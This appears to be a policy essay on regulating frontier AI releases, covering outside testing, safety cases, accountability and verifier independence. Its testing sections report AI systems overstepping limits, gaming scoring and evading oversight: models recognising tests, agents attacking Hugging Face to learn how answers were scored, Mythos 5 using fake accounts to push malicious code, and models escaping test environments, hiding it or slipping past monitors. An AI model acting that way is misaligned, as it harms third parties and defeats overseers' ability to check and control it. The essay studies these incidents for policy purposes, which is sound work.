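Outside evaluators often test an early version of a model. METR (2026) recorded its observations on Mythos 5.2 on 23 September, before the model's release on 9 November. METR had API access and some information from Anthropic. It thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research, but was uncertain. In October, METR completed a separate assessment with much more internal information. It now refers readers to that assessment for its broader view of how far AI is automating research at Anthropic.

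What an evaluator can conclude may depend on how much access it has. Ziosi and colleagues cite research showing that testers who see only a model's outputs tend to miss risks. Access to the model's internal workings or training data would help, but giving more people that access makes theft easier. Developers may also choose and pay the evaluator, decide what it examines, and hold a veto over unfavourable results. METR's agreement with Anthropic was unpaid, but Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

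Access can also depend on the developer's goodwill. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that neither company would let AISI test its new models. Anthropic had already declined once that month. AISI did later test Mythos 5.2 before its release, but a body that examines only the models it is offered can't promise the public much. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of legal powers to access models as one of the gaps in regulation.

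Required testing has a clear advantage over voluntary testing here. A law could require developers to give the evaluator the final version for a fixed number of weeks before releasing it. This would delay releases, but it would largely solve both problems.

### Models that recognise tests

A law can't so easily solve the problem of models that recognise tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that models were distinguishing between tests and real use more often, and warned that dangerous capabilities could go undetected as a result. In December, AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) described OpenAI as having the same difficulty. Unrealistic data or tool responses can reveal a test, for example if every customer of a simulated bank has a balance in round numbers.

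AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, is based on its testing of models before release. In one test, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reports this figure and adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its thoughts.

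The 96% figure counts the runs in which Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in a test. It doesn't show that the model faked good behaviour in those runs, because the model could consider this possibility without believing it and may have behaved exactly as it would have anyway. The figure also doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 can tell tests from real work. A model that considered this possibility on every task, real or not, would score close to 100% even if it couldn't tell them apart. To find out whether Mythos 5.2 can, we would need to know how often it considers the same possibility when real customers use it.

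Anthropic had an AI investigator examine each model's internal activity in transcripts from an automated audit of its behaviour, and a judge scored how far the model treated the situation as a test. A score of 6 or more out of 10 meant that awareness of being tested seemed to influence a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2 reached that score, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

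In one way, the 43% figure is more worrying than the 96%, because it covers cases where recognising the test seems to have mattered. But we can't tell from it what the choices were. The model might have decided against a dangerous action, or merely mentioned in its answer that the task looked artificial. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. That is fair, because the size of the effect determines how far to discount a clean result.

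A hypothetical model shows how large that discount could be. Suppose it misbehaves in 2% of runs when it doesn't suspect a test, and in 0.1% when it does. If it suspects a test in 96% of test runs but only 30% of real ones, it will misbehave in about 0.18% of test runs and 1.4% of real ones, about eight times as often. If suspicion made no difference to its behaviour, the two rates would be the same, however often it suspected a test. An evaluator could separately examine the test runs where the model showed no suspicion, but there would be only 40 of those in every 1,000.

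Recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave better. In July, during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, Claude Mythos 5 attacked real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in a simulation. The model often reasoned that its targets were part of the test, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model seems to think nothing is real.

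Newer models behaved better, but according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because the models' training had improved or because the models had become more aware of being in a test. An outsider has no good way to settle this from the test results alone.

Researchers can investigate whether a model behaves better because it recognises a test by suppressing the internal activity linked to that recognition. When Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, some kinds of misbehaviour became moderately more common. Researchers can also look for misbehaviour outside tests. OpenAI monitors its models during training and internal use, and has other AI agents search for misbehaviour. Internal use involves real work, but a company's programmers will use a model quite differently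 from 200 million people with bank accounts.

A model's ability to recognise tests mainly undermines tests of its behaviour. If a model recognises a hacking challenge and solves it anyway, it has still shown that it can hack. Tests of a filter or payment cap that works separately from the model are also unaffected, unless they rely on the model trying its hardest to get past the safeguard.

### What outside testing has caught

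Tests have found serious flaws before release. In May 2025, Anthropic disclosed that Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, had tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and advised against releasing it because it deceived people so readily. Anthropic continued training and reported that the problem was largely gone from the released model.

Government testers have also found weaknesses that led companies to strengthen their safeguards. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that CAISI and AISI had attacked early versions of its classifiers, separate programs that guard its models by detecting dangerous requests and answers. Some attacks worked by disguising harmful requests, and they led Anthropic to restructure part of the system instead of just blocking individual tricks. OpenAI said the same month that AISI had sent it more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its safeguards against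 biological misuse, and that it had used the reports to strengthen the protections of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5.

CAISI also found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could have let a skilled attacker take over the computer the agent was using and impersonate its user on other websites. OpenAI fixed them within one business day of hearing about them. The product was already available, so this was not a success for testing before release. But the same people could have found them a few weeks earlier, and a one-day fix would hardly have delayed the launch.

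Developers' own tests have also changed releases. *Overview*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, notes that earlier versions broke out of test environments and tried to hide what they had done, and that the final model did these things far less. Anthropic gave that model only to selected partners because of its skill at hacking. In 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several companies added safeguards to new models because tests couldn't rule out that the models would help beginners make biological weapons.

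Outside evaluators find more problems when they have deeper access. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes a METR report from May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI provided their most capable internal models and a lot of unpublished information for the report, and METR documented 44 incidents in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Preparing for an outside review can also uncover problems. Anthropic discovered one security incident only because it was collecting transcripts to share with METR.

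This record probably makes testing look better than it is. Companies like to announce the flaws they fixed, and nobody can count the ones that every tester missed, such as the Fable 5 jailbreak before another company found it. Still, the cases show that outside testers are particularly good at finding holes in safeguards, where a successful attack is hard to dispute and the developer can check whether the repair worked. If a law required only one kind of test, it should probably be outside testing of safeguards.

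### When the test itself causes harm

Evaluators have to let a model try to attack computers to find out whether it can, and this has repeatedly put outsiders at risk. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while the company was testing its models' hacking skills. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Two METR employees and a Redwood Research researcher spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices for the investigation.

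METR found that the agents' main motive was to learn how the test was scored, so that they could get credit for answers they had not earned (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Early reports had assumed that the agents wanted to steal the answers. Storing the answers more securely would not have removed the motive METR found.

AISI had a similar problem when it gave Mythos 5 internet access because a real attacker would have it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), it submitted malicious code to a software project and used fake accounts to press the person in charge to accept it. AISI says this caused no real-world harm.

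In four other incidents, Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during tests that an evaluation partner had built. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company found three of these incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts but missed the fourth, which dated from January. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

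More realistic tests are harder for a model to recognise as tests and better at drawing out what it can do, but they are more dangerous if something goes wrong. Evaluators can reduce the danger by isolating tests more strictly and watching runs as they happen. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes both measures, along with a review of how the institute designs its tests. AISI paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests after the incident and resumed most of its testing around the start of October.

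Britain doesn't require AISI's approval before a release. If it did, the pause would have meant that Britain had to choose between delaying new models for about two months and allowing their release without the tests. Any law that requires dangerous tests should therefore specify what happens when the evaluator has to stop testing, and should set containment standards for everyone who runs the tests. Without those standards, the law would increase the number of places where an accident like the one in July could happen.

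These incidents are a weak argument for dropping tests, because developers would run many of the tests anyway to improve their models. But a rule that applies only from release would miss such incidents, and AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) observes that risks now emerge earlier, during development.

### Whether weak tests favour a justification duty

Asking developers for reasons doesn't fully avoid the unreliability of tests, because the reasons come largely from the same tests. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe, general misalignment that the company doesn't know about. Misaligned models pursue aims that their developers did not intend. The report bases this argument partly on the claim that Anthropic's own alignment assessment makes such misalignment unlikely. It also lists as a limitation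 that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. A reviewer who doesn't trust the tests can't fully trust a claim based on them.

Anthropic also bases its argument on its experience with earlier models, on experiments in which it deliberately trained models badly, and on what it knows about how it trained the models it is assessing. A pass mark leaves out such evidence. A developer can also revise its argument after bad news from outside the tests. After the summer's incidents, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". The change was honest, but Anthropic still released more capable models in the following months.

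Monitoring, which developers might also argue will catch whatever the tests missed, is becoming harder to rely on. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind AISI's December findings, concludes that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected. In one experiment, according to 凤凰网科技, Mythos 5.2 tried to escape a weakly protected simulated environment while a monitor watched its actions but not its written reasoning. It escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the attempts it made, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps.

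A duty to justify has an advantage when the developer can stop relying on the model's good behaviour. The revised safety case for the invented agent depends mainly on a payment system that blocks spending above $100 a day. Engineers can test that system thoroughly, and it will work the same way for customers as in the test. A rule requiring week-long behaviour tests might give less protection, because the agent could detect that the bank is simulated and behave differently.

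Where no such limit exists, weak tests are a reason for caution under either rule. If a developer can't show how its model behaves outside a test, writing a justification won't supply the missing evidence. The developer can release the model to fewer people, give it fewer powers, or wait. Published weights are the hardest case because nobody can take them back, and users can remove the safeguards and run the model without monitoring. The argument for publishing them then depends almost entirely on capability tests showing that the model can't do serious harm, and those results are the most likely to be wrong if the testers didn't try hard enough.

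A failed test is usually more informative than a passed one, so a sensible law would block a release after a serious failure until the developer had fixed the problem. It would still require a developer whose model had passed to justify the release.

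## Who holds a developer's justification to account

A developer can write a persuasive justification for a release and suffer no consequences when the justification turns out to be wrong. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes answerability, a duty to explain a decision, from accountability, which exists only if a bad explanation can lead to correction or punishment. Most frontier developers now explain their releases in some form, but it is much less clear that anyone can hold them to those explanations.

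### Four parts of accountability

Full accountability for a release has four parts. A named person makes the decision, a reviewer can reject the developer's reasons for releasing, a record lets others check those reasons later, and the developer faces a penalty if the reasons were false or careless. We can see what each part adds by removing it from the example of the invented agent.

If a committee of 12 approves the agent, the engineers may assume that the lawyers have accepted the risk of week-long runs, while the lawyers assume that the engineers have tested them. After an accident, nobody could say who decided that those runs were safe, because nobody made that decision. Rosenbacke and colleagues would therefore require a named person, not just a committee or a job title. They don't want this person to take the blame for the whole company. Reviewers would later judge whether the decision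 was reasonable given what people knew at the time. Punishing every bad outcome would encourage people to act like a surgeon who refuses the sickest patients to keep the death rate down.

If the reviewer can't reject the developer's reasons for releasing an agent, the named person can release it even after a damning review. The review might help victims in court, but compensation can't undo the disclosure if the agent has sent a private email to a stranger.

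Without a written record, it is hard to hold a developer to what it claimed. If the developer tells the reviewer in a meeting that serious losses will be "rare", and they then happen in 1 run in 2,000, it can say that this is what it meant. A written claim that they will happen in fewer than 1 run in 10,000 is more useful because it could turn out to be false. The developer should also record objections before it decides. Adding them to the file afterwards makes it look as though the developer considered them, when they could no longer have changed the decision.

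Without a penalty, a developer that spends three months checking its reasons for release loses customers to one that copies last year's safety case and changes the model's name. The penalty should cover carelessness as well as lies, or developers will do best by not looking for problems. It shouldn't cover honest mistakes, because developers would then replace precise claims with vague ones.

### Offshore oil after Piper Alpha

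On 6 July 1988, an explosion and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, and killed 167 people. Government inspectors had visited the platform the previous summer and again the month before the fire. Oil & Gas Journal (1990) reported that Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, found these inspections "superficial to the point of being little use as a test of safety". The inspectors had been short of staff and had poor guidance.

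The first of Cullen's 106 recommendations, according to Thompson and Taylor's *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (2018), was that operators should have to submit a safety case for each installation. Britain made this law in 1992. From the end of November 1995, nobody could legally operate an installation in British waters unless the regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, had accepted its safety case.

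The regulator used this power. By March 1995, it had sent companies 13 notices about problems they had to solve before it would accept a case, and 575 about problems that might prevent acceptance. The Health and Safety Executive's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) reports that companies had satisfactorily resolved most of these problems by then, for example by installing new equipment and improving the fire protection of escape routes. The regulator thought its indirect effect might have been at least as large, since companies that expected someone to probe their arguments had good reason to check them first.

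It is harder to say how many lives this saved. The regulator looked at 13 installations whose safety cases included enough figures. The companies' estimates implied about four deaths a year across all 13 before the planned improvements and 1.19 afterwards, a reduction of about 70%. But these were the companies' own predictions, and three old platforms accounted for 82% of the reduction. The regulator also accepted that other laws, new technology and the shock of the disaster had probably contributed. In a survey of 21 companies, nine said the new regulations directly influenced how they managed safety, while ten others mainly credited Cullen's report.

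Charles Woolfson, an academic critic of the industry, wrote in *Safety on North Sea oil platforms* that the rate of deaths and serious injuries had not improved significantly since Piper Alpha. He also accused companies of "massaging" the injury statistics and blocking new rules. This is a serious challenge to the regulator's optimism, though injury rates mostly reflect falls and other everyday accidents, whereas safety cases concentrate on rare disasters. The offshore record is good evidence that companies fix problems when a reviewer can refuse to let them operate, but only weak evidence of how many deaths were prevented.

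### The Nimrod safety case

A safety case failed badly in the Royal Air Force. On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after fuel leaked onto a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up the aircraft's safety case. Another company, QinetiQ, was the independent adviser, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*.

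The Nimrod safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who investigated the accident for the government, called it "a lamentable job from start to finish". He later said in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017) that it had left 40% of the risks open or poorly controlled, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. None of the crews and engineers at the Nimrod's home base had helped to write it, and very few knew that it existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint presentation.

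Most of the people involved assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. AI developers face the same temptation. A company that has released ten models without a disaster may treat the safety case for the eleventh as a formality, even if the new model can do things the others couldn't.

The Nimrod case had an independent adviser and a thick file of records, but the ministry flew the aircraft, helped to write the case and decided whether it was good enough. No outside body could reject the case, as the offshore regulator could. *Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), a statement on the government's response, noted that the ministry accepted 80 of the 84 recommendations in December 2009. The ministry agreed to create an independent airworthiness authority and to make particular people, known as duty holders, responsible for safety.

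The evidence about this accident is strong because the inquiry examined three decades of the aircraft's history. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes Haddon-Cave's conclusion that a careful safety case would have found the fire risk and prevented the loss. One accident can't show how often safety cases fail, but Cullen had found many of the same faults in railway safety cases after the 1999 Ladbroke Grove train crash. Auditors of those cases tended to follow the paper trail and seldom asked whether the case was adequate. Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly.

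### Food ingredients that companies declare safe

American food companies can judge their own justifications for new ingredients in private. In 1958, Congress required FDA approval for new food additives but exempted substances that qualified experts generally recognise as safe, such as vinegar and flour. The FDA has interpreted this exemption as letting a company decide for itself that a new ingredient qualifies. *What additives are in your food?* (PBS News, 2026) reports that companies have been able to do this without telling the agency for nearly 70 years. *Whose Burden Is It Anyway?*, a 2025 critique, says the exemption grew until it displaced the rule.

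The FDA once examined these ingredients more actively. In the late 1960s, researchers found that cyclamate, a sweetener on the agency's list of safe substances, caused cancer in rodents. The FDA banned it and reviewed hundreds of other listed substances. But *Secret Ingredients*, a 2013 history, explains that in 1997 the agency, citing a lack of staff and money, proposed to replace its public reviews with voluntary notices from companies. If the FDA is satisfied with a notice, it replies that it has "no questions" and adds that it has not made its own finding about the ingredient. If the review is going badly, the company can ask the FDA to stop and may still sell the ingredient.

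*Out of balance* (Matouskova, Neltner and Maffini, 2023) examined 403 notices that the FDA completed between 2015 and 2020. In 57% of them, the company relied on a panel of experts, and in the rest on its own employees or those of a consulting firm. The panels had 732 seats in total, and seven people filled 46% of them. In 2017, the FDA published draft guidance on avoiding conflicts of interest, which advised companies not to use the same panel repeatedly. Matouskova and colleagues found that none of the panels in the next three years followed it.

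Neltner worked for the Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group, but anyone can check the counts against public notices. The counts are strong evidence that companies keep hiring the same reviewers, but not that those reviewers gave wrong answers or that anybody fell ill. The notices come only from companies that chose to contact the FDA. Researchers have reported that companies declared at least 1,000 other substances safe without contacting the agency, and those companies' reasons may well be weaker.

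On 11 August 2026, the FDA proposed making notices compulsory (*Substances Generally Recognized as Safe*, 2026). The agency's concerns include inadequate safety analyses and ingredients that companies may have sold after abandoning a review (Haynes Boone, *Your Review and Input Is Needed*). The rule is not yet final, and the FDA has extended the original 9 December deadline for public comments (Beach, 2026, *FDA extends comment period for GRAS proposed rule*). The proposal has seven exceptions, and some lawyers doubt that the agency has the authority to require notices at all (Gibson Dunn, *FDA Proposes Mandatory GRAS Notification for Food Substances*).

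If the FDA adopts the rule, regulators would gain a record of what companies claim, but companies still wouldn't need the agency's approval before selling an ingredient. California's AI law works in much the same way.

### Late reports and changing promises

On 25 March 2025, Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, to the public. About three weeks later it published a model card, a short report on the model and its tests. Critics complained that the card contained very little about dangerous capabilities, and Google added more detail at the end of April. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking commitments it had made at an AI summit in Seoul in 2024. Google replied that it had kept them. It had earlier said that the March release was only experimental, which is a weak excuse if the public can use the model, because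 an experimental release can do the same harm as any other.

Other developers did similar things. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 that July and published its model card in August. A developer that can decide when to give its reasons, or whether the duty applies to a particular model, may release the model first and justify it later. These cases don't show that the models were dangerous.

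California's SB 53 has since made some of these promises enforceable by requiring large developers to follow their own safety frameworks. The first prominent allegation that a company had broken this duty came in February 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI's framework required safeguards to keep such a model from acting against its developer's intentions, and that OpenAI had released it without them.

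OpenAI answered that its framework was ambiguously worded and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that could also work by themselves for long periods. It said its indirect tests suggested that this model couldn't, and that it was confident it had complied with the law.

OpenAI may be right about what it meant, but a company that writes its own rules shouldn't get the benefit of the doubt when they are unclear. Courts commonly read an ambiguous insurance policy in favour of the customer, because the insurer chose the words. A similar approach to safety frameworks would give developers a reason to write them clearly. The Midas Project can't ask a court to decide the matter under SB 53, because only the attorney general can seek the law's penalties.

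Developers can also change their commitments. In April 2025, OpenAI added a provision to its framework allowing it to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The following month, about a week before launching Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard it was about to apply, so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause training if its safeguards were inadequate. It argued that stopping alone would do little good while others continued, and promised regular public reports on risk.

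Some revisions are sensible, because a framework from 2023 would now be badly out of date. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares 12 company frameworks. All of them provide for updates, but only nine describe conditions for halting a release. A developer can therefore loosen a requirement just when it is about to become inconvenient. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish its reasons for a major change within 30 days of making it. It would be better if a weaker framework applied only to models whose training began after the change, unless an outside reviewer agreed to an exception.

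### What safety engineers say about AI safety cases

Researchers at the University of York, where much of the work on safety cases originated, think AI researchers have adopted the term without enough of the method. In older industries, engineers begin a safety case when they start designing a system, and update it until they retire the system. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that AI safety cases mostly justify releasing a finished model. They compare this to claiming that an aircraft engine is safe because it didn't fail in tests. Engineers trust an engine mainly because of the careful choices they made while designing it.

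A developer following this approach would first list the ways a model could cause harm. It might then record what dangerous material it removed from the training data, how it trained the model to refuse harmful requests, which safeguards it added because that training is imperfect, and how it would monitor the model after release. At each stage, a "risk owner" would decide whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it. For example, training with human feedback can make a model less dangerous but more inclined to flatter its users, and someone would have to explicitly accept that side effect.

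The main objection seems right, especially since the attack on Hugging Face happened during testing. But Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that Buhl and colleagues had also briefly discussed earlier stages. The worked example by Feakins and colleagues outlines an argument about two dangers, deception by the model and help with weapons of mass destruction, but it doesn't show that anyone could complete such an argument for a frontier model.

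They also disagree with Clymer and colleagues about turning guidance into hard standards, because they think a safety case should fit each system and change with it. But some parts of a product don't need a new argument every time. A regulator could set a fixed standard for the agent's payment cap and still require an argument about how the agent behaves over a week.

Confirmation bias is a deeper problem, because someone whose job is to show that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, warned about this in 2011 and recommended that engineers try to show that their systems are unsafe. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, similarly believes that writing safety cases would be bad for researchers' thinking, and would prefer them to collect evidence about risks. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case already involves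 collecting such evidence throughout development. They are right about the ideal, but the Nimrod case came from an industry with long experience of the method, and its writers still assumed that the aircraft was safe.

Haddon-Cave wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases", to remind people that they were managing risk and shouldn't assume safety. According to Feakins and colleagues, the Ministry of Defence later considered the change and rejected it. A new name probably wouldn't have helped much unless someone also had the job of looking for faults.

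Researchers also disagree about whether developers can write convincing cases. Greenblatt argued in 2025 that companies were unlikely to do so if extremely capable AI arrived within about four years, because they would struggle to secure their models against theft and to rule out that a model was secretly working against them. Joshua Clymer, lead author of *Safety Cases*, was more hopeful about present dangers such as weapons misuse, but didn't expect strong assurance against extinction-level risks for at least five years. Clymer thought the main benefit would be clearer thinking. For instance, a researcher who tries to write a complete argument has to consider faults too rare to appear in tests.

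If nobody can write a convincing case for releasing a very capable model, an honest reviewer has to reject every case, but under commercial pressure reviewers may start to accept weak ones. A developer can avoid this by seeking approval for a more restricted release, as the maker of the invented agent did when it limited the trial to 5,000 volunteers and a $100 daily cap.

### Who pays the verifier

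An independent verifier has little reason to reject a developer's case if the developer can replace the verifier. Suppose the verifier expects $10 million in future profit from the developer, and a rejection has a 50% chance of ending the relationship. Rejecting the case costs the verifier $5 million on average. Approving a weak case might cost it a licence worth $50 million, but only if somebody finds out. If the chance of discovery is 2%, approval costs $1 million on average, so the verifier makes more money by approving. Rejecting a weak case would make financial sense only if the chance of discovery exceeded 10%.

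The same incentive exists wherever a company chooses who judges it, as with the food panels. Rosenbacke and colleagues also mention Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that earned millions from the energy company Enron and approved its accounts before both collapsed. Sometimes the company does the checking itself. The American aviation regulator let Boeing check parts of its own work on the 737 MAX, and two of the planes crashed, killing 346 people. Accidents like these usually have several causes, so they illustrate the danger but don't show how large it is.

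In September, OpenAI endorsed the parts of the FRONTIER Act that would require independent audits, the first time it had supported such a federal mandate (CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). The endorsement is welcome, but under the bill the developer would hire its own verifier. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that all participating developers pay into a common fund managed by an independent body. Anthropic has suggested a similar fund. If the developer also had no say over who reviewed it, the $5 million cost of a rejection would disappear.

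NASA has a separate team check software whose failure could kill astronauts, and gives that team its own managers and budget. An AI verifier would need similar independence, because even a developer that couldn't stop the verifier's pay could restrict its access, narrow its questions or get it dismissed. The verifier would also need enough income from other work to survive losing access to one developer.

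Rosenbacke and colleagues take bank supervision as their main model. A supervisor can begin with a question, move on to a warning and then an order, and finally withdraw the bank's licence. It uses the milder measures far more often, but they work because the bank knows what could follow. The embedded evaluators that Anthropic has promised would have an employee's access but, as far as Rosenbacke and colleagues can tell, no power to stop anything. Swiss regulators had these supervisory powers over Credit Suisse and used many of them, but never the strongest, and the bank collapsed in 2023.

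### People who can object

A verifier should have at least one person whose job is to argue against release. For the invented agent, this person might get two weeks, a small team and a budget for simulated bank accounts. They would try to make the agent waste money, then write the strongest case for delay. Whoever decides on the release would have to answer each point in writing before approving it.

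The opponent's pay and promotion must not depend on the product's success. Even then, the exercise can become a formality in which people listen politely but don't consider the objections. In experiments published in 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that people who really disagreed with a group stimulated better thinking than people who were only playing the role. If someone at the company already has doubts about the release, that person would be a sensible choice.

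Whistleblower protection matters because managers may leave the people with the most serious doubts out of the meeting. Macchiarini's colleagues noticed that patients' records contradicted the published articles, which outsiders had no way of knowing. In 2024, journalists revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing their shares in the company. OpenAI then dropped this practice.

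SB 53 now forbids retaliation against employees who report catastrophic dangers or violations of the law, but only if their job involves managing the risk of critical safety incidents. It also requires large developers to set up an anonymous channel for such reports. An engineer who maintains an agent's payment system might not be protected, even if they were the first to see the agent ignore a spending cap. A better law would cover anyone who works on the product, including contractors. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that the supervisor should see the names of people who objected to a decision, and the public only that someone objected.

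An objection that reaches a company's board can still fail. The White House accord makes a board committee responsible for making sure that companies act on warnings, and OpenAI said in 2024 that its safety committee could delay a release. But in November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and had to accept his return within five days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. This shows that a board can have a legal power that it can't use in practice, although the dispute wasn't about whether to release a particular model.

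Rosenbacke and colleagues treat a power to stop as unproven until somebody has used or tested it under independent observation. A developer could test it during a staged release by having the board halt the next increase in users without warning and timing how long the company took to comply. This would delay the rollout by a day or two, and the board would also learn whether staff knew whom to obey.

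Nobody can hold a developer's justification to account if the next model arrives before the last one has been checked. OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorised traffic from their agents in May, but the company didn't understand its significance until an audit in July. Rosenbacke and colleagues want developers to publish how long each model took to build and how long an independent team took to check it, along with a rule for which checks must be complete before the next step. A growing gap between the two times would warn outsiders that the reviewers were falling behind, although the comparison doesn't measure safety, since a long review can be a poor one.

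### What the public should see

A developer can't publish everything in a safety case. A full account of how testers got past a model's biological safeguards would help an attacker do the same, and details of its training methods would help competitors. But secrecy also makes bad reasoning harder to catch. The Midas Project could make its allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex only because OpenAI had published both its framework and a report on the model. If OpenAI had sent those documents to a regulator in confidence, outsiders couldn't have compared them.

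A workable compromise is to give the verifier the full case and the public a summary. Rosenbacke and colleagues would have the summary name the person who made the decision and report whether anyone challenged it and what happened afterwards. The developer would have to say why it was withholding anything and for how long. It could keep the details of a dangerous test secret, but would have to disclose that the test took place. For the invented agent, the public version could include the claimed rate of serious losses, the longest run tested and the conditions that would end the trial, all of which would be useful to customers and of little help to a thief.

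Developers can publish this much without a law requiring it, and the first to do so would reveal little of use to its competitors. But publication alone leaves the decision with the developer, and customers are unlikely to read a 300-page system card before they connect their bank accounts.

### When paperwork displaces safety work

Critics of safety cases object that writing them takes up time that the few good AI safety researchers could spend testing models and making them safer. Complying with the British offshore rules cost companies an estimated £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion by the end of 1995, although this included repairs and other improvements. Some people in the industry complained that the rules created too much paperwork for no real gain in safety. One manager objected to writing separate cases for installations with identical designs.

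Haddon-Cave also argues that paperwork can make a system more dangerous, because people relax once they have a thick document as assurance that it is safe. Consultants sometimes wrote long reports to justify their invoices. They gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, and often knew little about how people used the equipment. The same could easily happen in AI, especially now that a language model can produce 200 pages of plausible safety argument in a few minutes.

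Defenders of safety cases reply that these are faults of bad ones, and that people can write better ones. Haddon-Cave recommends short, plain documents written by people who know the system, with most of the effort devoted to the worst risks. For the agent, 15 pages might be enough if the developer attached its test data separately. The people who handle customers' complaints should help write the safety case, since they know about the forged invoices and confused users that engineers rarely meet. A developer with ten similar products could write the common parts once.

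The offshore regulator also found that preparing a case could start useful arguments inside a company. One manager said that the regulations "forced us to go back to first principles". This effect is easier to check than the quality of a document's writing, because a reviewer can ask what the developer changed as a result of the safety case, such as a lower spending cap or a shorter time limit, and who asked for the change. If the developer can't name anything, the reviewer should suspect that it wrote the case after it had already decided.

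## What changes when a capability reaches very many users at once

A failure rate that would be excellent for a surgeon can be too high for a product with 200 million users. The maker of the hypothetical agent has 30,000 test runs without a failure, which is good evidence for a small trial. Whether they are enough for a worldwide launch depends on how often the agent could still fail and how many times people will use it.

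### What 30,000 clean runs leave open

Suppose each run has the same small chance p of a serious failure, and one run's result doesn't affect another's. The chance that n runs all go well is then (1 − p)^n. If p were high, a long clean record would take a lot of luck. The usual convention is to rule out any value of p that would have made the record less than 5% likely. The highest value left is the one for which

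(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

A harmful reaction that never appears among 100 patients in a drug trial could still affect up to 3% of later patients, as Aronson explains in *When I use a word . . . Medical powers of three*. This is an example of what statisticians call the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* takes the rule from a 1983 article by the statistician Hanley and recommends that every practising surgeon know it.

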